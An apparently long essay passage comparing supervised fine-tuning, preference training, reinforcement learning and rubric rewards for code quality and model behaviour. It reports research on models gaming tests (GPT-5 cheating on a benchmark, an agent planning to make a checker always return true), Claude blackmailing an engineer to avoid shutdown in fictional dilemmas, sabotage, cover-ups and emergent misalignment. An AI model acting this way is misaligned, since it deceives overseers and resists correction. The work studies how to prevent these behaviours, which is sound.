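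METR (2026) then ran a larger study using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The benchmark counts a solution as correct if it passes the project's tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

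Some rejected changes passed the tests but failed to solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus had fewer changes that failed the tests and more that maintainers rejected only for quality, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models.

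The comparison is harsh on the agents because they had a single attempt, while human authors usually revise their work after feedback. But it is lenient in that METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults.

If maintainers reject almost a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted, a reward model trained on single decisions would learn from very noisy labels.

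Newer models seem to have narrowed the gap between correctness and quality. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies with new experiments, tested leading models of October 2026 on FrontierCode, a benchmark of both correctness and quality. Including quality lowered their scores by only 1.25 to 7.59 points. However, a language model graded the quality, and a maintainer might be stricter.

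Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI points out that the tests in a merged change may be too strict because developers wrote them to check that change rather than every valid solution. Such a test has the same weakness as a single target answer. In an OpenAI audit that Kadam describes, at least 59% of the tasks had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. METR found this for only one of the 27 problems it checked. The figures are compatible because OpenAI audited tasks that models often failed, where faulty tests are more likely.

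### Training on tests alone

A reward for passing tests gives every passing program the same score. If training keeps only the programs that pass, in their old proportions, the delivery-fee model writes the target 33% of the time, the clear version 44% and the cryptic version 22%. The buggy version disappears, and the clear version becomes more common, whereas SFT made it less common. But the cryptic version is still half as common as the clear one.

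A test reward makes readable code rarer if bad code passes more reliably than good code, but otherwise it need not. Suppose that on a hard task, 5% of a model's programs just list the answers to tests the model has seen, and the other 95% are genuine attempts, of which 30% work. The listed answers always pass. If training keeps only the passing programs, in their existing proportions, the share of cheating programs rises from 5% to about 15%, although the reward was only for passing the tests. In the delivery fee example, a cheating program would return the right fees for orders of €20, €50 and €80, and nothing useful for any other order.

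Models exploit tests. Kadam cites an experiment in which GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks in a benchmark built to detect cheating. Kadam also cites a training run at a leading lab in which an agent planned to make a checking function always return "true". Rewarding correct code can therefore produce code that is neither correct nor maintainable.

Ordinary carelessness may have a similar cause. In SlopCodeBench, another benchmark that Kadam describes, 15 agents repeatedly extended their own programs, and the code's structure deteriorated in 77% of runs. Instructions about quality made the initial code cleaner but did not slow the decline. We might expect this from models trained on tasks that end as soon as the tests pass, since they never have to build on their own bad code. But the benchmark measures finished models, so it can't identify the cause.

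There is also evidence against a general decline. Kadam compared thirteen current models and found that the ones that solved more problems from recent programming contests also wrote code with far fewer maintainability issues (a correlation of −0.96). Developers probably trained the strongest models heavily on tests, and if so, this did not ruin their code. But they may also have trained them on quality, so the correlation doesn't show what training on tests alone would do.

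### Preferences about style

In *CodeUltraFeedback*, Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2024) tried to train on quality more directly. For each of 10,000 programming requests, they collected four answers from a pool of 14 models. GPT-3.5 scored each answer from 1 to 5 on one of five qualities: readability, style, efficiency, explanation or instruction-following.

The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama in several ways. For SFT, they used about 96,000 answers that GPT-4 had written to other requests. For DPO, they used the highest- and lowest-scored answers to 9,500 of the requests in their own dataset. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each scored the results from 1 to 10, comparing them with the same reference answers. The last column gives the share of problems solved in one attempt on a version of the Codex problems extended with more tests.

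| Further training | GPT-3.5's score | GPT-4's score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.46 | 4.72 | 33% |
| SFT | 5.83 | 5.84 | 46% |
| DPO | 6.79 | 5.08 | 36% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.08 | 5.85 | 37% |

With GPT-3.5 as the judge, DPO on preferences improved code quality much more than SFT on target answers did. With GPT-4 as the judge, SFT did better than DPO, and adding DPO to SFT brought no improvement. Each judge favoured the method whose training data it had supplied, so neither can be treated as neutral.

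Two of the researchers also rated 100 answers. Their readability ratings agreed more closely with GPT-3.5's than with GPT-4's, which gives the DPO result some support. But all those answers came from the model trained with both SFT and DPO, so the ratings can't show which helped more. GPT-3.5 also rated programs that failed their tests about as highly as programs that passed, while GPT-4 rated working programs clearly higher. Part of GPT-4's lower score for DPO may therefore reflect bugs, especially as DPO after SFT cut the share of solved problems from 46% to 37%.

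Human decisions may be a better source of preferences. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) takes many of its preference pairs from the history of public projects, where each merged change to a file provides an old version and a new one that somebody accepted. With those from other sources, it has more than 350,000 pairs in several programming languages, covering correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability together with maintainability.

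Paul and colleagues tested more than 50 existing reward models and found they had limited ability to judge anything but correctness. They then trained their own models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, which can score a program on whichever of the five criteria a user chooses. These models' scores are closer to a maintainer's judgement than GPT-3.5's are. However, people merge changes for many reasons, so two versions that differ in readability may differ in other ways too.

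A reward model that ranks pairs correctly may also fail when it is used to train a policy. As with the early summary models, the policy might learn to write programs that score well but that no reviewer would accept. Kadam counted only five studies, out of 628, that trained a model with a reward model for readability or maintainability.

### The same signal used in three ways

Kadam's own experiments come closest to a fair comparison of SFT with its rivals. They used static analysers, which inspect code without running it and list likely faults. (Linters, which programmers use to catch bad style and common mistakes, are the most familiar kind.) Kadam trained two Gemma 4 models in three ways:

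- SFT used solutions that passed the tests and in which the analysers found no fault.
- DPO used pairs of passing solutions, and preferred the one with fewer faults.
- Reinforcement learning gave a reward for passing the tests with no faults.

All three methods thus trained on the same kind of judgement, unlike the methods in the summary experiments. After training, each model wrote four solutions per task, and the analysers and some public tests were used to pick one. The table shows the results for the larger model, which has 31 billion parameters. Cognitive complexity rises with nested and interrupted logic. Another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, gave the readability scores.

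| Model | Issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity | Readability score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training, one solution | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 |
| No extra training, best of four | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 |
| SFT, best of four | 16.7 | 8.5 | 4.54 |
| DPO, best of four | 15.1 | 8.7 | 4.51 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of four | 12.9 | 8.4 | 4.51 |

Reinforcement learning removed the most issues, but the differences in complexity and readability between the four "best of four" rows are within the margin of error. People who rated a sample of the code, including Kadam, gave the three trained versions average ratings within 0.07 points of the untrained model's, well within the margin of error of about 0.26. On the smaller Gemma model, readability scores rose slightly after SFT and reinforcement learning and fell slightly after DPO.

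This counts against the idea that good code needs reinforcement learning instead of target answers. When both used the same signal, reinforcement learning was clearly better only on a count closely tied to that signal. Most of the improvement in readability came from writing four solutions and choosing one, with no extra training. However, the signal came from analysers, so the experiment is little evidence about a reward based on reviewers' judgements. The SFT data had also gone through the same filter, and unfiltered target answers might have done worse.

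Training appeared to make the larger model's code less correct. All three trained versions solved 8 to 11 percentage points fewer of the extended Codex problems in one attempt than the untrained model did, but they showed no such loss on contests held after the model's training. The untrained model had probably seen the older problems before and already solved 96% of them, so it had little room to improve.

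### Linters and complexity measures

On ordinary code, analysers agree fairly well with people. Kadam rated 440 programs for readability and maintainability before looking at their automatic scores, and the ratings correlated at −0.81 with the number of issues the analyser reported. A team could use an analyser to sort programs roughly into better and worse with little effort.

The agreement weakens once a model revises its code to reduce the count. Kadam also tested a method in which a model revises its code in response to the analysers' warnings until few remain. For the larger Gemma model, this cut the issues from 19.2 to 10.2 per 1,000 lines, a better result than any of the training methods achieved. Yet on all four models tested, the readability score was lower than for picking the best of four solutions. In a separate user study that Kadam cites, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions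 that had passed the CodeQL analyser. This is over-optimisation against a fixed set of rules rather than a learned reward.

Complexity measures can also rate cryptic code as simpler than clear code. The best-known one, cyclomatic complexity, counts the separate paths through a program. In the delivery-fee function, the target and the clear version each have two paths, one for free delivery and one for paid. The cryptic version has only one, so it gets the lowest complexity score.

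Larger studies that Kadam summarises give such measures mixed support. An analysis of about 24,000 human ratings found that cognitive complexity was related to how long people took to understand code and how hard they found it, but not consistently to whether they understood it correctly. Another study compared 787,562 pairs of functions written by people and models, and found that complexity measures added little beyond length.

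A count of faults has an even simpler flaw when it is the only reward, because a program with no code has no faults. In one reinforcement learning experiment that rewarded only quality, the model produced empty programs and comments. The usual remedy is to reward quality only when the code also passes its tests, as Kadam did. That rules out empty programs, but the cryptic delivery fee code would still earn the full reward if the analysers found no faults in it.

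A language model can read code for meaning, so it might detect the trick, but it is unclear how reliable its judgments are. In one study that Kadam cites, models' readability scores for Python had almost no correlation with people's (0.02), and in another, merely renaming variables or adding comments changed the scores. Kadam's own judge did much better, correlating at 0.79 with the same 440 human ratings. It was a newer model with a detailed scoring guide, which may explain the difference. However, most of those ratings covered short, self-contained programs, while a maintainer also has to know what the rest of the project looks like.

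## Where fine-tuning on written answers works well

In Kadam's experiments, SFT made code about as readable as reinforcement learning did, once analysers had filtered the target answers. Two other experiments are stronger evidence for written answers, because they trained helpfulness and integrity, which are abstract behaviours, with ordinary log loss. In one, training on a thousand good examples turned a pretrained model into a decent assistant. In the other, training on written advice about other people's ethical dilemmas changed what a model did when it faced a dilemma itself.

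### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers, without preference comparisons or reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from websites where people answer questions, explain how to do things or write stories. They wrote 200 themselves and adapted the other 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the researchers kept the style of the answers consistent.

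Crowd workers then compared the model, also called LIMA, with other systems available in April 2023. For each of 300 new prompts, they saw two answers and picked the one they preferred or called them equal.

| Other system | LIMA's answer equal or better | Other system's answer better |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% | 57% |
| Claude | 46% | 54% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% | 42% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 65% | 35% |

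The middle column includes ties, which makes LIMA look better than it would on wins alone. Bard won more of their comparisons than LIMA did. LIMA did better than DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, but the companies started from different pretrained models, so this isn't a fair test of the two methods. Alpaca is a cleaner comparison because the researchers made it by fine-tuning the same LLaMA model on 52,000 examples. Crowd workers preferred LIMA, so a small set of carefully chosen answers can beat a much larger one.

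Zhou and colleagues explain this with their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which of its many ways of writing to use with people. If so, the target answers only have to point to something the model can already do, without defining helpfulness or gentleness.

LIMA's results on conversation fit this idea. The model was first fine-tuned only on single questions and answers, and it failed in 15 of 42 conversation turns. After the researchers added 30 example conversations to the training data, it failed in 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty examples are far too few to teach a model how conversation works, so the model must already have had most of the ability.

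The hypothesis works less well for judgement about harm. Only 13 of the training prompts were malicious or toxic, each answered with a full or partial refusal. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 where the user's intent was malicious. One user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to stop it barking at night, and asked what would look natural. LIMA suggested an antihistamine and described how to give it. Thirteen refusals were evidently too few to stop the model learning a narrower rule, such as refusing when the request sounds criminal, just as a model trained on a few gentle replies can learn to apologise instead of to be gentle.

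LIMA used no reward model, but people's judgements also helped select its training examples. The 400 answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were those users had voted highest, each with a score of at least 10. In a test with a smaller model, removing the quality and style filters lowered the average rating of its answers by half a point on a six-point scale. Using up to 16 times as many filtered examples brought no improvement. So LIMA is good evidence that developers can train without a learned objective, but weaker evidence that they can do without comparing answers at all.

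### Worse predictions, better answers

Zhou and colleagues also measured perplexity, a way of expressing log loss per token. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. On 2,000 Stack Exchange answers held out from training, LIMA's perplexity rose during training, but so did ChatGPT's ratings of the answers LIMA generated. Ouyang and colleagues had seen the same pattern in InstructGPT's validation loss.

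Because perplexity did not show which version of the model gave the best answers, the researchers read the model's answers to 50 other prompts and picked a version from between the 5th and 10th passes through the data. As with InstructGPT, this is evidence against using log loss to measure quality, but not against using it for training.

### Style without knowledge

In the same month, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, examined what a weaker model gains from a stronger one's answers. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of text, mostly conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. At first the results looked excellent, with crowd workers rating about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

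The researchers then measured how closely the style matched ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's answers to the same prompt vary, so the last column shows how closely a second ChatGPT answer matched the first.

| Measure | LLaMA before | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
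| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

An authoritative tone is an abstract behaviour because no particular words produce it, and SFT taught it almost completely. Most of the change happened within the first 20 million tokens. The models' text also became less toxic, although nobody had trained them against a toxicity score.

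Training on the conversations did not improve the models' knowledge. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, a model wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, much as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong. On a test of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 20% to 15% after training on the conversations. Training on 6,000 short questions and answers like those in the test raised it to 27%, close to ChatGPT's 31%. Format may explain part of both changes, because the test counts only exact matches, which favours a model that has learned to answer in a few words.

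Gudibande and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to draw on what it already knows, and they cite Schulman and Goldberg's warning about training a model on facts it doesn't know. The "false promise" they describe is therefore about knowledge, and their experiment is some of the best evidence that SFT works well for tone.

It also casts some doubt on LIMA's results, since crowd workers judged that model too and may have rewarded confident, tidy answers. Preference comparisons would have the same problem, because a reward model fitted to those workers' choices would learn to favour the same kind of answer.

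### The reward scores of Llama 2

Meta released a family of chat models two months later. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the developers got notably better results when they replaced millions of public examples with their own, and they stopped collecting these at 27,540. When they checked 180 human-written answers against the fine-tuned model's, the model's were often just as good. So they put more of their effort into collecting comparisons between answers, and eventually gathered more than a million.

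In one of their charts of reward scores for successive versions, the version fine-tuned on Meta's own target answers scores far above an earlier version and close to the RLHF versions. This suggests that fine-tuning on good written answers had already achieved most of the improvement the reward model could measure.

However, small differences in score can matter. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 0.4 means people would prefer the higher-scoring answer 60% of the time, yet two broad distributions that differ by 0.4 would overlap almost entirely on a chart. The reward models were also imprecise. Meta trained one for helpfulness and one for safety, and each gave the higher score to the answer people preferred only about 64% of the time on its own subject. When people thought one answer was significantly better, accuracy rose to 94% for the safety model and 81% for the helpfulness model.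 According to the reward models' scores, Llama 2 did not beat ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety until the third version trained with RLHF.

SFT and RLHF are also less distinct in practice than they may seem. Meta didn't use PPO until the fourth RLHF version. Before that, the largest model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the developers fine-tuned it on the single answer the reward model scored highest, much as they would in SFT. They also trained the smaller models on these selected answers.

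When the developers trained the third version only on answers from the previous version, it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions largely fixed the problem, so fine-tuning on even well-chosen answers can weaken an ability that those answers don't cover.

### Advice about other people's dilemmas

LIMA and the imitation models were tested on requests fairly similar to their training examples. A harder test of SFT is whether training on written answers can change a model's behaviour in situations that look nothing like the training examples.

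Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model handles a company's email and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues then looked for training that would prevent such behaviour in general. Without extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time across three kinds of scenario, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

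As an obvious first remedy, the researchers had Claude generate thousands of similar scenarios and respond to them, then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it resisted the temptation. This had surprisingly little effect.

The researchers then changed how Claude wrote the target answers by instructing it to think carefully about its role, be open, and respect rules and norms. They deleted these instructions before training, so the model learned to respond that way without being told to. The actions in the transcripts were the same as before, but Claude explained its ethical reasons more often.

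Finally, they built a dataset in which the user has the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or escaping oversight. Claude drafted each reply, compared it with the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), and rewrote it to fit better.

| Target answers used for SFT | Size (tokens) | Took the bait |
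|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | 3 million | 19% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | 1% |

The advice worked as well as the largest set of rehearsed scenarios, using about 1/28 as much text. It was also much less like the test, since the model never had to act on its own behalf. Advice on the same subjects without the final rewrite barely helped, so the subject matter can't explain the result.

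Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit for many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on the similar scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in this audit, while the model trained on advice did best of those they compared. They found the same problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model. It had trained on similar scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. Training on cases like the test can therefore hide a problem, because the test may no longer detect it.

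The researchers also tried selecting transcripts with a learned objective, the preference model they used for RLHF. The result was even worse than the 15% above, for which a language model had simply checked whether Claude resisted. They think the preference model, much like Claude, was poor at recognising good behaviour in such situations.

These results show that target answers can teach an abstract trait and that their wording matters a great deal, but they don't show that SFT is better than reinforcement learning. The researchers mostly used SFT because it let them try many datasets quickly, and they report similar effects from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards.

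### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on text without prompts or answers. Language models wrote this text, which included documents about Claude's constitution and stories in which AIs behave admirably. The researchers trained a pretrained model to predict the text, then fine-tuned it on ordinary chat transcripts. For comparison, they trained another model on the transcripts alone.

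Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate was probably so high because this model had much less safety training than the finished Claude Sonnet 4. Many of the stories showed an AI handling a difficult conversation calmly, and none were about blackmail. The researchers suspect that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when its safety training doesn't cover a situation, and pretraining includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AIs. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when a scenario gave the AI a different name, which supports this explanation.

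This was supervised training on log loss, but it doesn't quite support fine-tuning on one answer per prompt. The model learned facts about its constitution better from documents than from the same information rewritten as questions and answers. The two formats were closer on open-ended questions about its values.

The improvement also lasted through later training. The researchers used reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness to train four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had already been trained on the documents. Those three stayed ahead of the fourth. Anthropic's released models go through all three steps, and Kutasov and colleagues say that training on the written material cannot replace good reinforcement learning. They don't expect it to stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encourage cheating.

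### Why reasons might help

Suppose the AI in a target answer replies politely to Kyle about the shutdown and does not mention the affair. Several habits would produce this reply, but they lead to different behaviour in other situations. Suppose also that a learner starts with three of these habits, assigns them equal probability, and predicts the same reply from each.

Suppose the target also includes a reason: "Threatening him to save myself would be wrong, however good my goal." If a model with the third habit is 20 times as likely to write this sentence as a model with either of the other two, the learner's probabilities for the three habits change as follows.

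| Habit | Belief after the reply alone | Belief after the reply and the reason | If its instructions favour sabotaging a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps private matters out of emails | 33% | 5% | May sabotage it |
| Does whatever it is told | 33% | 5% | Sabotages it |
| Won't harm people to reach a goal | 33% | 91% | Refuses |

As with the replies to the nursing student, more examples of the same kind wouldn't help. One sentence of explanation accounts for most of what the model learns, because a model with the wrong habits would be unlikely to write it.

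Log loss has an effect similar to a list of habits, although a neural network doesn't keep such a list. The target includes the words of the reason, so the model can lower its loss only by making those words more likely. Since the model writes one token at a time, the reasons it gives also influence the action that follows. After training on advice, Claude responded to the blackmail scenario by listing its options, rejecting blackmail as manipulative and deciding to accept the shutdown.

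A model could also learn to recite reasons without acting on them, just as the imitation models learned to sound authoritative without knowing the facts. The advice experiment is evidence against this, because the model was trained only on advice and tested on its actions. It is less clear that the reasons themselves caused the result, since the instructions and rewrites that added them may have improved the answers in other ways too. The researchers did not train a model on the improved answers with only the reasons removed.

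### Traits that nobody meant to teach

Fine-tuning on narrow examples can also spread harmful traits. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and harmful replies to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

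Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, so fine-tuning on code was not the cause. Neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that was presented as educational. The same security flaw suggests a helpful assistant when it is shown to a student as an example, but one that betrays the user when it is slipped into their program. This supports the idea that models draw conclusions from the apparent reasons for an answer as well as from the answer itself.

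The effect occurs in several models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code lowered scores for good behaviour in all four model families tested, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen series. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice, and it reviews possible explanations. Some researchers have found features inside models that correspond to a kind of character and help to cause the effect. Soligo and colleagues found that a broad change of character is an easier solution for the model than a change limited to the training task.

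In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied how the learning rate changed during training, looking for a model that fitted the narrow data as well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no convincing case of one. The harm affected some questions much more than others. A model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how badly it would answer afterwards, so the damage depends on the original model as well as the data.

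Models fine-tuned on insecure code can become hostile even though the code contains no insults or threats to copy. This suggests that SFT teaches more than wording, but it also means developers may find it hard to predict from the data what a model will learn. Even harmless examples can have odd effects. Betley and colleagues later found that training on outdated names for birds could shift a model's apparent identity.

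Minder and colleagues, whose work *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* also describes, object that training only on narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training, and they recommend mixing in ordinary examples. In terms of the three habits above, ordinary examples would count against a general change of character, since a hostile assistant would be unlikely to write them. Experiments that use only narrow data therefore show that SFT can transmit a broad trait, but not how often it does so in a normal training run.

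### Good behaviour that stays narrow

Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, takes a less hopeful view in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also notes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic had used the methods of Kutasov and colleagues on every model it released from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, so those methods evidently leave serious problems unsolved.

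The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues describe the best of many datasets, and the training in their first attempt generalised poorly. Lindsey is writing about alignment training as a whole, which at Anthropic includes reinforcement learning. His assessment is therefore a reason to doubt that any current method reliably teaches good character, but it doesn't favour learned objectives over written answers.

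Training on bad examples easily changes a model's behaviour on other kinds of prompts, while training on good examples often doesn't. This may be because a model trained as an assistant is already likely to give good answers, so it can fit a few more with a small change that applies only to similar prompts. Such a model is very unlikely to give answers that secretly harm the user, so fitting them takes a larger change, and a change of character may be the easiest. This would also help explain why the first 10,000 transcripts improved Claude's behaviour so little, since Claude had written them itself and already avoided misbehaving in most of the test scenarios.

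## Reference answers and rubrics used as scores

Kutasov and colleagues improved their target answers, then trained the model to copy them. Another option is to keep the written answers as they are and use them only to score replies the model writes itself. Comparing this with ordinary SFT is the most direct test of whether copying is the problem, because both methods can learn from the same prompts and answers.

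### From exact matches to similar meanings

*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that SFT can itself be seen as an extreme form of scoring. Suppose a model answers a prompt many times and gets a reward only when an attempt matches the target answer word for word. The reward for a match is 1 divided by the answer's probability, which makes up for how rarely a match occurs. On average, reinforcement learning with this reward makes the same update as SFT. For the hundred-token answer with a probability of 1 in 38,000, one attempt in 38,000 would get a reward of 38,000, and every other attempt would get nothing, however good it was.

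Reinforcement learning with supervised reward (RLSR) also gives credit for answers that resemble the written one in meaning. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, had a pretrained model write eight answers to each prompt. They converted these and the written reference answer into embeddings, and used the cosine similarity as the reward:

r = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a is the embedding of the model's answer and b is the embedding of the reference, so a reply that opens with "I'm so sorry" can score well against a reference that opens with "That must sting". The model was then trained on this reward by reinforcement learning, with a weak KL penalty.

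The researchers trained three pretrained models on 100,000 prompts with answers from each of two datasets, TULU and INFINITY. The table shows each model's length-corrected win rate against a GPT-4 model on AlpacaEval, which uses a model to judge responses to general requests. The researchers trained the RLSR models in the table using the larger of two embedding models.

| Model and data | SFT | RLSR | SFT, then RLSR |
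|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, TULU | 4.1% | 7.2% | 10.6% |
| Qwen 7B, TULU | 8.3% | 14.2% | 17.5% |
| Qwen 32B, TULU | 14.1% | 20.1% | 20.5% |
| Llama 8B, INFINITY | 14.9% | 10.8% | 30.5% |
| Qwen 7B, INFINITY | 21.0% | 30.4% | 31.9% |
| Qwen 32B, INFINITY | 37.1% | 42.2% | 46.5% |

RLSR did better than SFT in five of the six cases, and SFT followed by RLSR did best in all six. RLSR scored higher than SFT on creative writing every time, although its best result was only 6.9%. The reward didn't depend on anyone choosing between answers, so some of the advantage that people credit to preferences may come from scoring the model's own attempts.

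Wang and colleagues also ran 18 standard tests, mostly of knowledge and reasoning. With the smaller embedding model, RLSR beat SFT on 9 to 16 of them, depending on the model trained and the data. But RLSR won some of these only because it changed the model less. On one hard knowledge test, Llama scored 33% before training, 23% after SFT on TULU and 34% after RLSR with the larger embedding model. The researchers used the same SFT learning rate for all three models, and a lower one might have done less damage.

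RLSR failed most clearly on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required format. On the TULU data, SFT raised Llama's score from 18% to 58%, while RLSR left it at 14% or 21%, depending on the embedding model. An answer in the wrong format can mean almost the same as the reference, so the reward barely drops. Applying RLSR after SFT raised the score to between 63% and 66%.

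### What similarity misses

A similarity score can also misjudge tone. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for how much a reply discusses the rejection and one for how kind it is. If the reference is (4, 1) and a harsh reply on the same subject is (4, −1), their similarity is 15/17, or 0.88. A kind reply that mostly offers help with the next essay, at (2, 2), scores lower, at 0.86. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more and may capture tone better, but comparing them still combines subject and tone in a single score.

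Scoring by similarity to a reference also keeps part of the single-target problem, because different wordings of the reference's idea can score well but other ideas score lower. If the reference compares time to a train, a good metaphor about a thief will score lower than a dull one about a railway. A reply better than the reference also loses points for differing from it. Wang and colleagues assume that closer answers are better, and they suggest testing reward models in place of similarity.

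### A rubric for the rejected essay

A rubric lists criteria that a good reply should meet, so replies don't have to be compared with a single text. Each criterion has a weight, and a language model judges whether the reply meets it. The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

For the user whose essay a magazine rejected, the rubric might have four criteria: the reply acknowledges the setback (weight 2), lays no blame on her (3), offers a next step (2) and says nothing false (3). Suppose the model writes these four replies:

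| Reply | Criteria met | Score | Score minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That must sting. I'm sorry." | Setback, no blame, nothing false | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| "Another magazine may suit it better. Shall we look for one?" | No blame, next step, nothing false | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| "How disappointing. Every great writer's first essay was rejected." | Setback, no blame | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| "Obviously, magazines turn down weak essays." | Nothing false | 0.3 | −0.3 |

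The mean score is 0.6. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the usual algorithm for this kind of training, makes replies that score above the mean more likely and replies that score below it less likely. It reinforces both good replies equally, although they share almost no words and take different approaches. SFT on either one would have made the other less likely.

GRPO also divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores, about 0.21 here, so the four updates become +0.9, +0.9, −0.5 and −1.4. If all four replies had the same score, the model would learn nothing from them. But if three scored 0.80 and the fourth 0.79, the fourth would get an update of −1.7, larger than the harsh reply's. A tiny, perhaps accidental difference can therefore have a large effect, which is another way a learned score can favour one of several equally good answers.

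### The same answers as targets and as references

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of using expert knowledge on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by doctors. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 of the prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. In every row of the table except the first, a judge gave each reply an overall score from 1 to 10, which GRPO used as the reward.

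| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge sees only the prompt and reply | 23.9% |
| Judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge sees a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge sees a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Judge sees a rubric that doctors wrote | 34.8% |

Using a judge without any guidance beat SFT by only 3.5 points. Showing the judge a reference answer added almost 8 points, so the reference answers contained useful information that SFT had failed to teach. Turning the reference into a rubric added about 4 more.

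HealthBench favours rubric training, however, because it also scores answers with rubrics. A model trained to meet many separate criteria will tend to do well on it, while one that imitates a doctor's brief reply may not, even if a patient would prefer the brief reply. In a separate experiment, rubric training also raised accuracy on multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7% in relative terms compared with training on a judge's unguided scores, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned to score well with this kind of judge.

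### Who writes the criteria

HealthBench had 262 doctors from 26 specialties write its rubrics, but few developers can afford to have doctors do this for every training prompt. Gunjal and colleagues used language models that could see a reference answer to write the criteria for their main training sets, which have about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts, with an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt. In their HealthBench comparison, rubrics written this way worked about as well as the doctors' rubrics. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

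A rubric drawn from one reference answer can recreate the problem of training on a single correct answer. For example, one medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severely acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents, and the rubric makes that dose an essential criterion. A reply that recommended a different but equally safe dose would lose those points, and if the reference were wrong, every correct reply would lose them.

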